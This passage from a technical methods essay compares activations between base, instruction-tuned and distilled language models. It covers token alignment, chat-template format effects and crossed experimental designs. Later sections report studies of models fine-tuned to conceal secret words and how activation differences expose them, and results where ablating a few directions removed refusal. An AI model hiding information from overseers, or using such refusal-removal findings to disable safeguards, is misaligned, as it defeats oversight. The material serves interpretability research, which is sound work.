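therefore gives half its weight to a vector without a counterpart in model A.

Averaging can also shorten activations. The average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71. If one tokenizer splits more words than the other, its model's averaged activations will tend to be shorter, and a crosscoder could wrongly represent that model's features as weaker.

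The last token also has a weakness in early layers. Before the first layer, the vector at "9" is just the embedding row for "9" and contains nothing about 1989. Attention has to bring that information over from "198", so the last token should work better in middle layers. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compared ways of representing a word that a tokenizer had split and found a larger gap between using the first and last piece in lower layers, which is consistent with this. The last piece was generally better for grammar tasks, but the first was best for recognizing names. The study used models such as multilingual BERT, in which the first piece can attend to the later ones. It can't in a causal model, so the result for names may not carry over.

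Both choices have produced sensible results. Ognev and colleagues used the last token to train one dictionary of features for all four models. When each model selected its own features, the typical feature's strength had a correlation of about 0.79 between models. Dravid and colleagues used averages to search for neurons that respond to the same text in independently trained models, including Qwen2.5. When they shuffled the positions in one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number no longer grew steadily with model size. The matches therefore depended on the alignment. But the two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show which choice is better. Shuffling is also a much larger error than being off by one token.

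Research on distillation doesn't settle it either, because it usually combines probabilities. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) warns against averaging log-probabilities over a span, since a token that covers k pieces would get only 1/k of their total. Adding them is correct because

$$\log p(\text{"1989"}) = \log p(\text{"198"}) + \log p(\text{"9"} \mid \text{"198"})$$

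*X-Token* (2026) uses the same chain rule to merge the tokens in each of its chunks. No such rule exists for activations, so neither summing nor averaging them is correct by definition.

A researcher can test the two choices within a single model. If its vocabulary contains both a whole word and the pieces, the researcher can give it the same sentence twice, once with the single token and once with the pieces. The weights and the text stay the same, so the better choice is the one that gives the smaller distance from the single-token activation:

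$$\|h(\text{last piece}) - h(\text{whole})\| \quad \text{or} \quad \|\bar{h}(\text{pieces}) - h(\text{whole})\|$$

The test should cover many words and the layer under study. It is imperfect because the model may rarely have seen the word split that way. For Qwen2.5 and the distilled models, the choice of token within a span makes no difference on ordinary content, where every span has one token on each side, but it matters for a think tag that Qwen2.5 receives as several text tokens. The last of these tokens is the natural match because it is the first position at which Qwen2.5 has processed the whole tag.

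### The same text in a different context

Let π(p) be the position in model B's input that matches position p in model A's. The difference at a matched pair is

$$h_B(x_B, \pi(p)) - h_A(x_A, p)$$

Alignment ensures that the tokens at p and π(p) cover the same text, but the rest of $x_A$ and $x_B$ can still differ. A system prompt that appears only in Qwen2.5's input therefore still affects every matched pair in the question, even if the alignment skips the prompt.

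In distillation, it can be useful to give the teacher and student different contexts. *SimpleOPD* (2026) turns the student's response back into text and runs the teacher on it after a prompt in the teacher's own chat format. This makes sense when the goal is to get the teacher's best assessment of the response. But when a researcher wants to know what training changed, using different formats confounds the comparison even if the response text matches exactly, because differences in activations may come from the formats as well as the weights.

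### Tokens without a counterpart

Some tokens have no match in the other input. A researcher can leave them out, pair them by role or report them separately. For Qwen2.5 and the newer distilled template, I suggest the following:

| Distilled model | Qwen2.5 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| begin-of-sentence marker | none | leave out |
| none | system turn | leave out |
| user marker | start-of-turn marker, "user", line break | pair by role, using the line break |
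| "Where is Paris?" | "Where is Paris?" | match one to one |
| none | end-of-turn marker, line break | leave out |
| assistant marker | start-of-turn marker, "assistant", line break | pair by role, using the line break |
| opening think tag, line break | none | report separately |

Leaving tokens out is the simplest option when the question concerns the content. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, for example, left out Llama's date tokens, which gave them the same 19 positions for Qwen and Llama. Gemma had only 16 because it has no system role and puts the same instructions inside the user's turn. They left the entries for the missing positions empty in their results instead of looking for substitutes.

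In an activation comparison, it is better to leave the entry for an unmatched token empty than to record a zero, because zeros would lower the average difference and make the models look more alike. SimpleOPD starts each position with the student's own log-probability and replaces it only where it finds a match, so an unmatched token shows zero difference between teacher and student. This is harmless in training because the student learns nothing at that position.

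Pairing by role works best when two groups of template tokens serve the same purpose. Qwen2.5 opens the user's turn with three tokens, the last of which is a line break, and the distilled model opens it with a single user marker. The argument for using the last token of a window also supports pairing the line break with the user marker, because at both positions the model has processed the whole header and the user's text comes next. The paired tokens are still different and have different embedding rows, so these pairs shouldn't be averaged with the content pairs.

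An opening think tag has no good partner in Qwen2.5, so the researcher cannot compute an activation difference for it. They can still study the tag within the distilled model, for example by measuring how much its activation varies between questions, or compare it with the same tag in a second model that uses the same template. Keeping these results separate matters because activations at tokens without a counterpart may also reflect real effects of training.

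### Averaging over positions

A few template tokens can have a large effect on an average. Suppose a prompt has 95 content tokens whose activations differ by 1 and 5 template tokens whose activations differ by 10. The mean difference is

$$\frac{95 \times 1 + 5 \times 10}{100} = 1.45$$

The five template tokens supply 50 of the total 145, or 34%. Squaring the differences raises their share to 500 of 595, or 84%.

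The result also depends on prompt length. With only four content tokens, as in "Where is Paris?", the mean would be 6 and the template tokens would account for 93% of the total. With 995 content tokens, the mean would be about 1.05. Someone who compared short questions with long ones might conclude that training had changed the activations on short ones almost six times as much, although every content token differs by exactly 1.

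Averaging the difference vectors instead of their lengths can make the imbalance worse. Suppose all the differences in the 100-token prompt are at right angles to each other. The 95 content vectors then add up to a vector of length 9.7, and the five template vectors to one of length 22.4. Over 100 prompts, the content sum grows only to about 97 if the differences keep pointing in new directions, while the template sum grows to 2,236 if its differences are the same every time, as they are at prefix positions. The template sum is then 23 times as long as the content sum, up from about twice as long for one prompt. Real content differences often share a direction, which is what researchers hope to find, but the average mixes that direction with a constant one from the template.

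Averaging in stages doesn't remove the effect of template tokens on the mean. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 ways to combine a text's activations into one vector, includes a method that averages within four segments and then averages the four results. In the example above, where 95 content tokens have a mean of 1 and 5 template tokens have a mean of 10, averaging the two means would give (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, because the 5 template tokens would count as much as the 95 content tokens. Reporting each group's mean and token count is clearer and lets readers calculate any combined average they need.

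## Separating the effect of format from the effect of training

After matching positions, we still have to choose which format to give each model, because the surrounding tokens affect the activations at those positions. Let a be the format normally used with the earlier model, A, and b the format normally used with the later model, B. Then h(A,b) is model A's activation at the chosen token when the prompt is in B's format. In the running example, a is Qwen2.5's chat format and b is the distilled models' format.

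### Four choices of format

| Choice | Difference | Question it answers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| each model in its own format | h(B,b) − h(A,a) | How do the models differ in normal use? | The result mixes training with format. |
| both in A's format | h(B,a) − h(A,a) | What did training change for inputs that A already handled? | B may not do what it learned to do in its own format. |
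| both in B's format | h(B,b) − h(A,b) | What did training change for inputs that B's users send? | A may never have learned the markers. |
| both on plain text | h(B,plain) − h(A,plain) | What did training change for ordinary text? | Some changes may appear only in a chat. |

Giving each model its own format makes sense when comparing models as people use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used different formats to measure how much better reasoning models solve mathematics problems than their base models do. The base models read a short question-and-answer prompt without a template. The distilled reasoning models read their native template with an added instruction to reason step by step, so some of the gap in accuracy could come from the prompt. Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing a base model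 steered toward reasoning with the same model unsteered, using identical prompts.

Researchers can remove part of the mismatch without changing either template. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the numbers that base and instruction-tuned models choose. Prompts for the base models end in "A:", and the instruction-tuned models' replies start with "Answer: ", so both kinds of model have to give the number next. Otherwise, Qwen3-0.6B under its default template would begin with an opening think tag with probability 0.99965. In an activation comparison, the same method would help at the last position of a prompt, although the markers before it would still differ.

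Running both models in A's format can hide the change under study, because a distilled model may answer without reasoning if the prompt lacks its usual markers. Running both in B's format avoids this problem. Minder and colleagues did this when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same chat-formatted text. For many light fine-tunes, the two formats are the same because the developer kept the parent model's template.

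Most models were trained on plain text, and the activation difference lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* relies on it. But comparing models only on plain text can miss much of what training changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two models' activations were similar at every depth on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts from a test of instruction following.

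### The crossed design

A researcher can measure the format effect directly by having both models read both formats:

| | Format a | Format b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | h(A,a) | h(A,b) |
| Model B | h(B,a) | h(B,b) |

Comparing two cells in the same column gives the effect of the weights, and comparing two cells in the same row gives the effect of the format. Comparing the models with each in its own format changes both weights and format at once.

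To separate them, start from h(A,a) and make one change at a time. Changing only the weights adds h(B,a) − h(A,a), and changing only the format adds h(A,b) − h(A,a). If the two changes acted independently, adding both to h(A,a) would give exactly h(B,b). The amount by which this prediction misses is the interaction:

$$I = h(B,b) - h(B,a) - h(A,b) + h(A,a)$$

Rearranging gives the full decomposition:

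$$h(B,b) - h(A,a) = \underbrace{[h(B,a) - h(A,a)]}_{\text{weight effect}} + \underbrace{[h(A,b) - h(A,a)]}_{\text{format effect}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The equation holds for every prompt. It also holds for averages over prompts, because it only adds and subtracts vectors.

The interaction is also the difference between the two weight effects:

$$I = [h(B,b) - h(A,b)] - [h(B,a) - h(A,a)]$$

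If I is not zero, training changed the activation differently in the two formats. This is expected when a model has learned to reason after a particular marker, because its parent model had learned little about that marker.

### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the four cells are

$$h(A,a) = (1, 0), \quad h(A,b) = (1, 3), \quad h(B,a) = (2, 0), \quad h(B,b) = (2, 3.5)$$

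| Quantity | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| each model in its own format | (1, 3.5) | 3.64 |
| weight effect in format a | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| weight effect in format b | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| format effect in model A | (0, 3) | 3.00 |
| format effect in model B | (0, 3.5) | 3.50 |
| interaction | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 |

A researcher who gave each model its own format would measure a change more than three times as long as either weight effect, and mostly along the second axis, where the format has its effect. If that axis represented something like "about to reason", the researcher might attribute to training a change that came almost entirely from the markers.

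The weight effect depends on the format. In format a, training changes only the first number, while in format b it changes the second as well. Neither result is more correct, so it is better to report both weight effects than to average them. Averaging gives a weight effect of (1, 0.25) and a format effect of (0, 3.25), which add up to the total of (1, 3.5), but it hides the interaction by assigning half of it to each effect.

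Squared lengths don't add up in the same way. The squared lengths of the weight effect, format effect and interaction are 1, 9 and 0.25, a total of 10.25, while the squared length of the full difference is 13.25. Writing w for the weight effect and f for the format effect,

$$\|w + f + I\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|f\|^2 + \|I\|^2 + 2\,(w \cdot f + w \cdot I + f \cdot I)$$

The missing 3 comes from the last term, because the format effect and the interaction point in the same direction. With an interaction of (0, −0.5), the full difference would have a squared length of 7.25. A statement such as "format explains 68% of the change", which divides 9 by 13.25, therefore has no clear meaning.

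Dividing each part's dot product with the full difference, D, by the squared length of D gives shares that add up to 100%. In the example, the shares are 8% for the weight effect, 79% for the format effect and 13% for the interaction. Each share measures only how far that part moves the activation along D, so it is negative if the part moves the activation in the opposite direction.

### Crossing Qwen2.5 with a distilled model

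The crossed design takes four runs per question:

1. Render the question in both formats and save the two lists of token ids.
2. Run both models on both lists.
3. Record the activation at the last content token in all four runs.
4. Compute both weight effects, both format effects and the interaction for each question before averaging.

Giving both models the same list of ids makes the weight effect easy to define. That effect then includes the changed embedding rows, which the row-swap test can separate. But DeepSeek reused Qwen's ids for its own markers, so a Qwen prompt is strange in the distilled model's format. It has a user turn that starts with the word "system", an assistant turn containing only a line break, and a second user turn that starts with "user" and contains the question. An assistant marker, another user marker and the word "assistant" follow the question.

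At the question mark, this context is odd but readable. At the end of the prompt, the distilled model is still in the middle of a user turn, so comparing activations there would be pointless. Giving the model Qwen's markers as ordinary text avoids the false role markers, so h(B,a) is worth running both ways.

The format effect can also be split into smaller steps. Let a′ be Qwen's format with the whole system turn removed. Then

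$$h(A,b) - h(A,a) = [h(A,a') - h(A,a)] + [h(A,b) - h(A,a')]$$

The first bracket gives the effect of removing the system turn, and the second gives the effect of replacing the markers. Making these changes in the opposite order can give different numbers, for the same reason that the weight effect depends on the format. If the system turn accounts for most of the effect, adding the same instructions to both inputs may remove much of it.

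### Studies that crossed weights and formats

The closest precedent is *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026), which collected all four cells for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Format a was raw text and format b was the instruction-tuned model's chat template. The prompts were 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions.

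Nakamura put the difference vectors for the harmful requests into a matrix and counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of their total squared length. This count, the effective rank, is low when training shifts the activations for every prompt in much the same direction. The table converts the published ratios into approximate numbers of directions.

| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
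|---|---|---|---|
| each model in its own format | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| both models in the chat template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| instruction-tuned model, template against raw text | 54 | 60 | 40 |

Matching the template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. This is good evidence that format can change the conclusion. It doesn't mean that format caused half or three quarters of the difference, because effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors covers, not their length.

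The choice of token position may explain part of the reduction. Nakamura recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. In raw text this token is the end of the request, which varies between prompts, while a chat template normally ends every prompt with the same token. Subtracting the activations in one format from those in the other would spread the differences over many directions. Repeating the experiment with the last content token in all four cells could show how much of the reduction remains.

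Nakamura also tried to recover the refusal direction, which is the difference between the instruction-tuned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After matching the template, the main direction of the matrix had a cosine of 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, about the same as before, because a shift common to both kinds of prompt dominated it. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts raised the cosine to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma.

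The paper calls this last step difference-in-differences, but it compares two kinds of prompt within one format, while the interaction I compares two formats for the same prompt. The higher cosine is also less surprising than it looks, because the average column of the new matrix contains the refusal direction by construction. That column is exactly $r_B - r_A$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the differences between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in each model, and $r_B$ is the refusal direction.

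Removing the directions found by the matched comparison gives stronger evidence that they affect refusal. When Nakamura removed the three main directions of the template-matched matrix, Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99% to 0%, Qwen's from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Removing three random directions left the rates at 94% or above.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight pairs of models in three of the four cells, leaving out the base model with a chat template. Maczan counted how often the models denied having feelings or limited their own abilities, as in "I'm just an AI". The rate was 12% for base models on plain text, 36% for instruction-tuned models on plain text and 53% for instruction-tuned models with their template. Of the 41-point difference, 24 points came from changing the weights and 17 from adding the template. Without the fourth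 cell, the results can't show whether changing the weights would have made the same difference with the template in place.

Maczan made a similar measurement inside the models. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model's average middle-layer activation on plain text fell between the base model's activation and the instruction-tuned model's activation with its template, on average 38% of the way from the first to the second. If this position was measured by projecting onto the line between those two activations, 38% is the weight effect's share as defined above. The remaining 62% combines the format effect and the interaction, which can't be separated without the fourth cell. But the averages seem to come from text that the models generated, which differed between conditions, so some of the 62% could reflect the generated text rather than how the models processed the prompt. Maczan treats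 the figure only as supporting evidence.

### When a model reads a foreign template

One objection to the crossed design is that model A never learned the markers in template b, so h(A,b) may reflect A's failure to process them. Subtracting h(A,b) from h(B,b) would then measure that failure instead of what B learned in training.

This problem occurs in practice. Researchers who replicated Anthropic's crosscoder found that a chat template often broke the base version of Gemma. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base could not parse chat-template tokens, so it received raw prompts while the instruction-tuned model received chat prompts. Philosophy-of-mind vocabulary rose from below a noise floor of about 9% in the base model to between 25% and 34% in the instruction-tuned one. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training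 and format.

Some researchers keep each model's own chat template. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) does this by design when comparing Gemma 4 models of four sizes, even though their templates differ. A reasonable argument for this is that using another model's template could introduce a larger change than the mismatch it removes.

The best reply is to report the weight effect in both formats and in plain text, and to check that each model still answers sensibly in the foreign format. If all three weight effects agree, confusion is an unlikely explanation, because all three formats would have to confuse A in the same way. If only the effect in format b differs, A's difficulty with the template is a serious possibility.

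When the weight effects differ between formats, the four cells cannot show why. A large interaction could mean that B learned something specific to its format, that A failed to process the markers correctly, or both. Using plain text doesn't resolve this either, because it may not elicit the behaviour that B learned.

Checking the answers is useful but crude, because a model can answer well even if an unfamiliar marker has shifted its activations, as long as later layers compensate. The tokens at the end of the prompt can also cause a bad answer when the activations at the question are normal. Base models often fail to answer questions sensibly in any format, so each model needs its own plain-text baseline.

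Accuracy isn't a reliable measure of how familiar a model is with a chat template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on the same 200 mathematics questions with and without their own chat templates. The template lowered accuracy for all six, usually by a lot. A drop in accuracy under an unfamiliar template therefore doesn't prove that the unfamiliar markers caused it.

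A more direct check would use the positions under study, comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the words of the question in each format, starting from the second word. If these probabilities barely change, the markers probably haven't disrupted how the model processes the question. This check is a proposal, and it would still miss changes that don't affect next-word predictions.

### One model under two formats

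Running one model on both formats is a simple first control. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the input. Nakamura compared each instruction-tuned model with and without its template. For all three families, this gave a higher effective rank than comparing two models in their own formats, as the table above shows. A change of format alone can therefore produce a high rank, so a high rank is not by itself evidence of extensive training.

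The same control can test a whole analysis. The researcher could train a crosscoder on one model's activations under two formats, or translate their average difference into words, exactly as in the planned comparison of two models. Any difference the method finds between the formats cannot be an effect of training. If a "reasoning" feature appears both in this control and in the planned comparison, it needs further evidence before anyone attributes it to distillation. No study described here has used the control this way.

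Maczan's results show that such a format effect can resemble a learned trait. Removing the template from the same instruction-tuned weights raised the rate of claims such as "I feel" from 1% to 15%. In three models, adding one fixed vector to the activations restored disclaimers that had become less frequent without the template. In Gemma 2 9B without the template, the vector raised the disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. A random vector of the same length had little effect on Gemma and Llama, but it lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points for reasons Maczan could not explain, which makes the evidence from Qwen weaker.

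### The spread between prompts as a yardstick

An activation difference of length 3 could be large in one model and trivial in another. Comparing it with the variation between ordinary prompts gives it a scale. Blasi Núñez and colleagues do this with a measure they call activation shift. They first rescale every activation to a standard length, where d is the number of entries in the vector:

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

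They then measure how widely model A's activations spread around their average $\bar{a}$ on neutral prompts, and divide the squared change between the two models by that spread:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{mean}_x\, \frac{1}{d}\|N(h_A(x)) - \bar{a}\|^2, \qquad \text{activation shift} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\|N(h_B) - N(h_A)\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 0 means the direction of the activation hasn't changed. A shift of 1 means it has moved as far as a neutral prompt typically lies from the average. Two neutral prompts chosen independently would differ by about 2, because each varies around the average.

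The study measured the shift for 20 secret-word versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and three other models. The neutral prompts were statements such as "The train departs from platform four at nine o'clock." The in-domain prompts were attempts to make the model reveal the word.

| Model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, in-domain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
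| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

Both models in each pair read the same template and system prompt, so the differences in their activations come only from the weights. On neutral prompts, training moved activations by 4% to 9% of the average squared distance between two independently chosen prompts, compared with 13% to 36% on in-domain prompts.

The same scale would work for format effects. Replacing $h_B$ with h(A,b) and $h_A$ with h(A,a), while keeping the same σ² in the denominator, gives a format shift. A format shift of 0.5 at the last content token would mean that the format alone moved the activation further than the secret-word training did on neutral prompts in any of the four models. This use of the measure is a proposal, and none of the studies above reports a format effect in these units.

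The measure ignores changes in length, so it would give a shift of zero for the weight effect in format a of the two-number example, where the activation goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The spread depends on the prompts, and the study used only ten short neutral statements. A more varied set would probably have a larger spread and make every shift look smaller. At a fixed prefix position, the activation is the same for every prompt, so a spread measured only there would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

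Comparing in-domain prompts with neutral ones can also help to identify a format effect. In the secret-word models, the shift on in-domain prompts was 2.7 to 5.1 times the shift on neutral ones, as expected if training most affects the behaviour it teaches. A change of markers should affect mathematics problems and remarks about the weather more equally. If Qwen2.5 and a distilled model differ by the same amount on both, format may be responsible, which is a good reason to run the crossed design.

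### A control model trained on the new template

A more expensive control deals with the foreign-template objection directly. Starting from A's weights, the researcher trains a third model, C, on ordinary answers without reasoning, written in format b. C then knows the markers but hasn't learned to reason. The difference between the original models splits into two parts:

$$h(B,b) - h(A,a) = [h(C,b) - h(A,a)] + [h(B,b) - h(C,b)]$$

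The first part is the effect of reading and learning the new format. The second part is what the reasoning training added beyond that, based on a comparison of two models that are both familiar with the template.

The training answers determine what C controls for. If A generates the answers and the researcher only puts them into format b, C learns the format and little else. If the answers come from DeepSeek-R1 with the reasoning removed, C also learns the larger model's style, so h(B,b) − h(C,b) isolates the effect of the reasoning more closely. With the newer distilled template, the prompt ends inside a think block, so each training answer has to begin by closing it. C would then learn to skip its reasoning, which makes the last content token a better place than the end of the prompt to compare C with B.

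*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses similar controls to study emergent misalignment, a behavioural effect in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. All but one of its harmful datasets have a matched control with the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Across 104 control models, the average change in misalignment was −0.023, so the format and subject alone had almost no effect on average. One control, trained on secure code, reached 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. A control can therefore have effects of its own, so using several datasets is safer than relying on one.

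*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) used ordinary mathematics training as a control for defences that reduce one risk but increase another. It matched the amount of training in four cases. In two, the defence raised the other risk by 35.2% and 19.6%, while the control lowered it. In the other two, both raised it: the defence by 35.7% and the control by 10.1% in one case, and the defence by 56.3% and the control by 19.9% in the other. Ordinary training therefore reproduced about a third of the increase in those two cases. With only the untrained model for comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the defence.

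Neither study measured activations, so using such a model to correct activation differences is still a proposal. The amount of training would need to be controlled carefully, because reasoning transcripts are much longer than answers, and B would train on many more tokens than C from the same number of examples. Training C a second time with a different random seed would show how much two controls differ by chance.

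Using a low-rank adapter would reduce the resources needed to train C, but the usual settings freeze the embedding table. C would then embed DeepSeek's markers with Qwen's original rows, while B uses retrained ones, so h(B,b) − h(C,b) would still include part of the change in format. Making the rows for the renamed ids trainable avoids this.

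## When differences at template tokens are real

Leaving template tokens out of a comparison avoids many format problems, but it can discard some of the best evidence of what training changed. Chat training teaches a model what to do after a role marker, and part of what it learns may appear in its activations at the marker. Differences there are easiest to interpret when both models receive the same input and have already been trained on the template.

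### Familiarity with the template

If an earlier and a later model read the same token ids, any difference between their activations at an assistant marker must come from the weights. If the earlier model had already learned the template, the difference shows how later training changed its response to the marker. If it had never seen the marker, the difference also includes whatever the later model learned about the marker's purpose.

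For example, at the assistant marker, a chat model trained to give short, polite answers may represent both that its turn has started and that its answer should be short and polite. Any model trained on the same template would learn to represent the start of its turn, so that part of the difference isn't specific to training on short, polite answers. The base model might treat the unfamiliar marker as computer code, and subtracting its activation would then add "not code" to the apparent effect of training.

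Familiarity with a template is a matter of degree, because a base model's training data may include web pages that contain some chat markers. A quick check is to measure the probability a model gives to the template's own tokens. After Qwen's start-of-turn marker and the word "assistant", a model that has learned the format should give a line break a probability close to 1. A low probability is harder to interpret, because developers often train a chat model to predict only the assistant's text, so it may have learned to use the markers without learning to predict them.

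### Chat features on template tokens

In the crosscoder study of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens. A feature counted as chat-only if its vector in the base model was at most about a fifth as long as its vector in the chat model. Both models received the same text, so a marker given to only one of them can't explain these features.

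Chat-only features could still be an artifact of how the crosscoder was trained. The usual method penalizes long directions, which can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even if the base model uses the feature. The crosscoder can also use other features to reconstruct the same concept in the base model. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much each chat-only feature helped explain the base model's activations. They found that most of the chat-only features from the usual method were not specific to the chat model.

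The 40% comes from a second crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, so the figure probably isn't an artifact of the crosscoder. But a feature that only recognizes a start-of-turn marker would also pass if the base model had never learned that marker.

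Some of the chat-only features respond to more than the template markers. One responds to personal questions and reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Another responds to stereotypes. It reached 47.9 on a message about disliking French people and stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb. The markers were the same within each pair of messages, so a feature that responded only to them would have had similar values for both.

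For any feature that fires on template tokens after the user's message, a researcher can run this test by keeping the template fixed and changing the message. The test doesn't work on tokens before the message, because activations there can't depend on what the user writes. The examples above come from chat-only features in general, so they don't show how many of the 40% would pass.

### Replacing activations only at template tokens

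Minder and colleagues also tested whether activations at template tokens affect what the chat model writes. The procedure combines activations from both models:

1. Run the base and chat models on the same conversation and save their activations at layer 13, the middle layer.
2. Take the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else.
3. Feed this mixture through the remaining layers of the chat model.
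4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's usual ones.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{mixed}} \,\|\, p_{\text{chat}}) = \sum_t p_{\text{mixed}}(t)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{mixed}}(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

Over 512 conversations, with replies written by the chat model, the average divergence was 0.239 for full replies and 0.507 for the first nine tokens scored, which are the second to the tenth of each reply. The first token would have been too easy, because the model predicts it at the last template token, where the mixture has the chat model's own activation. With natural logarithms, the divergence would be about 0.507 if the mixture gave a probability of 100% to a token to which the chat model gave 60%.

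These numbers should be compared with a baseline, the divergence with the base model's activations at every position. The paper shows this baseline only in a bar chart, but its reported percentages allow a rough estimate. Adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 selected features to the base model's activations reduced divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%. The template replacement did about as well or slightly better, so the baseline over those tokens must be about 1. The paper also reports that divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens as over full replies. If that ratio holds for the baseline, its value over full replies is about 0.35 or less.

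| | First nine scored tokens | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| base activations everywhere (estimate) | about 1 | about 0.35 or less |
| chat activations at template tokens | 0.507 | 0.239 |
| reduction from the template replacement (estimate) | about half | about a third or less |
| reduction from using all crosscoder features | 78% | 59% |

Halving the early divergence is a large effect for so few tokens. The model predicts the fifth word of a reply from the activation at the fourth, which is a content token, so in the mixture that activation came from the base model. The upper layers could get the chat model's information only by attending back to the template tokens. An analysis that deleted those positions would miss this effect.

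The other half of the early divergence remained, along with most of the divergence over full replies. Chat training therefore also changed how the model processes content, and this change seems to matter more as the reply gets longer.

The base model's unfamiliarity with the template may explain some of this result. The team that replicated Anthropic's crosscoder found that the official chat template often broke the base version of this model. If it did so here, part of the improvement came from removing the base model's disrupted activations at the markers. The disruption would also have affected the base model's content activations, which the replacement left in place. The experiment is good evidence that template tokens matter to the chat model, but it can't show how much of the effect is due to anything more than familiarity with the format.

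A control run that replaces the same number of content tokens, such as the last few of the user's message, would show whether the effect is specific to template tokens or occurs with any recent tokens. A second run, repeating the replacement between two chat models that share a template, would remove differences in how familiar the models are with the template.

### Refusal and the tokens after the question

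Template tokens after the user's message are a natural place to look for refusal. They are the first positions where the model has processed the whole message, and at the last of them it predicts the first token of its reply. If the model is about to refuse, its activations there should therefore show some sign of it.

Minder and colleagues cite supporting work by Leong and colleagues (2025), which found that chat models' ability to refuse relies on information gathered at the template tokens. If so, someone who studies refusal only at content tokens could miss much of the mechanism. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model to refuse less often and keeps its template. Both versions were trained with the same markers, so a difference at the assistant marker could directly reflect the change in refusal.

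### Secret words before the user's message

The secret-word study by Blasi Núñez and colleagues meets both conditions. Its four original models had already been trained on their chat templates, and each received the same input as its 20 fine-tuned versions.

The 20 user prompts were neutral requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and none mentioned the secret word or the guessing game. At each position, a second model described the activation difference four times. The researchers counted a success if at least one description contained the word.

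The prefix positions, before the user's text, revealed the word most often:

| Model | Positions with the most successes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | template tokens of the system turn |
| Llama-3.3-70B | template tokens of the system turn |
| Gemma-3-27B | template tokens of the user turn |
| Gemma-3-12B | the word "a" in the system prompt |

Success rates were lower within the user's text, mostly under 30%, but more even across the fine-tuned models. Deleting everything before the user's message would therefore have removed the best evidence of what these models had learned. The assistant turn at the end of the prompt was the least informative, so recording only the last position would have been a poor choice.

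The describing model may be partly responsible for the weak result at the assistant turn. It also did poorly for most models in the word-analogy test at the role name and the line break, two of the three tokens that open the assistant's turn. The secret word might be present there in a form that the describing model can't describe.

The researchers also searched the descriptions for terms that suggest concealment, such as "hint" or "secret". These terms were most common at positions within the system prompt. Except in Gemma-3-12B, positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal the concealment, perhaps because the descriptions are too short to cover both. Checking several prefix positions is therefore safer than relying on one. The concealment result depends more on the choice of search terms than the secret-word result does, because a language model wrote the list of concealment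 terms.

### The words that failed the control

A describing model might mention a common word regardless of which vector it receives. To check this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions for each fine-tuned model named the other models' secret words. Most words appeared considerably more often in the descriptions for the model trained to hide them, as expected if the descriptions reflect the training.

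"Book" failed this control, and "song" did to a lesser extent. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of cases where the secret was another word, so a success for "book" is weak evidence that the method found anything. Each of the 20 words counts for 5 percentage points of the average, so these two could raise it by up to 10 points.

A later experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained the describing model further on activation differences from six of the secret-word models, including "book" and "song", and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which descriptions named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, averaged over positions. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, but the further training made descriptions more likely to name "snow", which reached 12.6% for one of the other words. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

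### Many prompts, one measurement

Using 20 prompts doesn't give 20 measurements at a prefix position, because each model's activation there is the same for every prompt. The differences are 20 copies of one vector, and four descriptions per prompt give 80 descriptions of that vector. If one description names the secret word with probability q, the chance that at least one of four does so is

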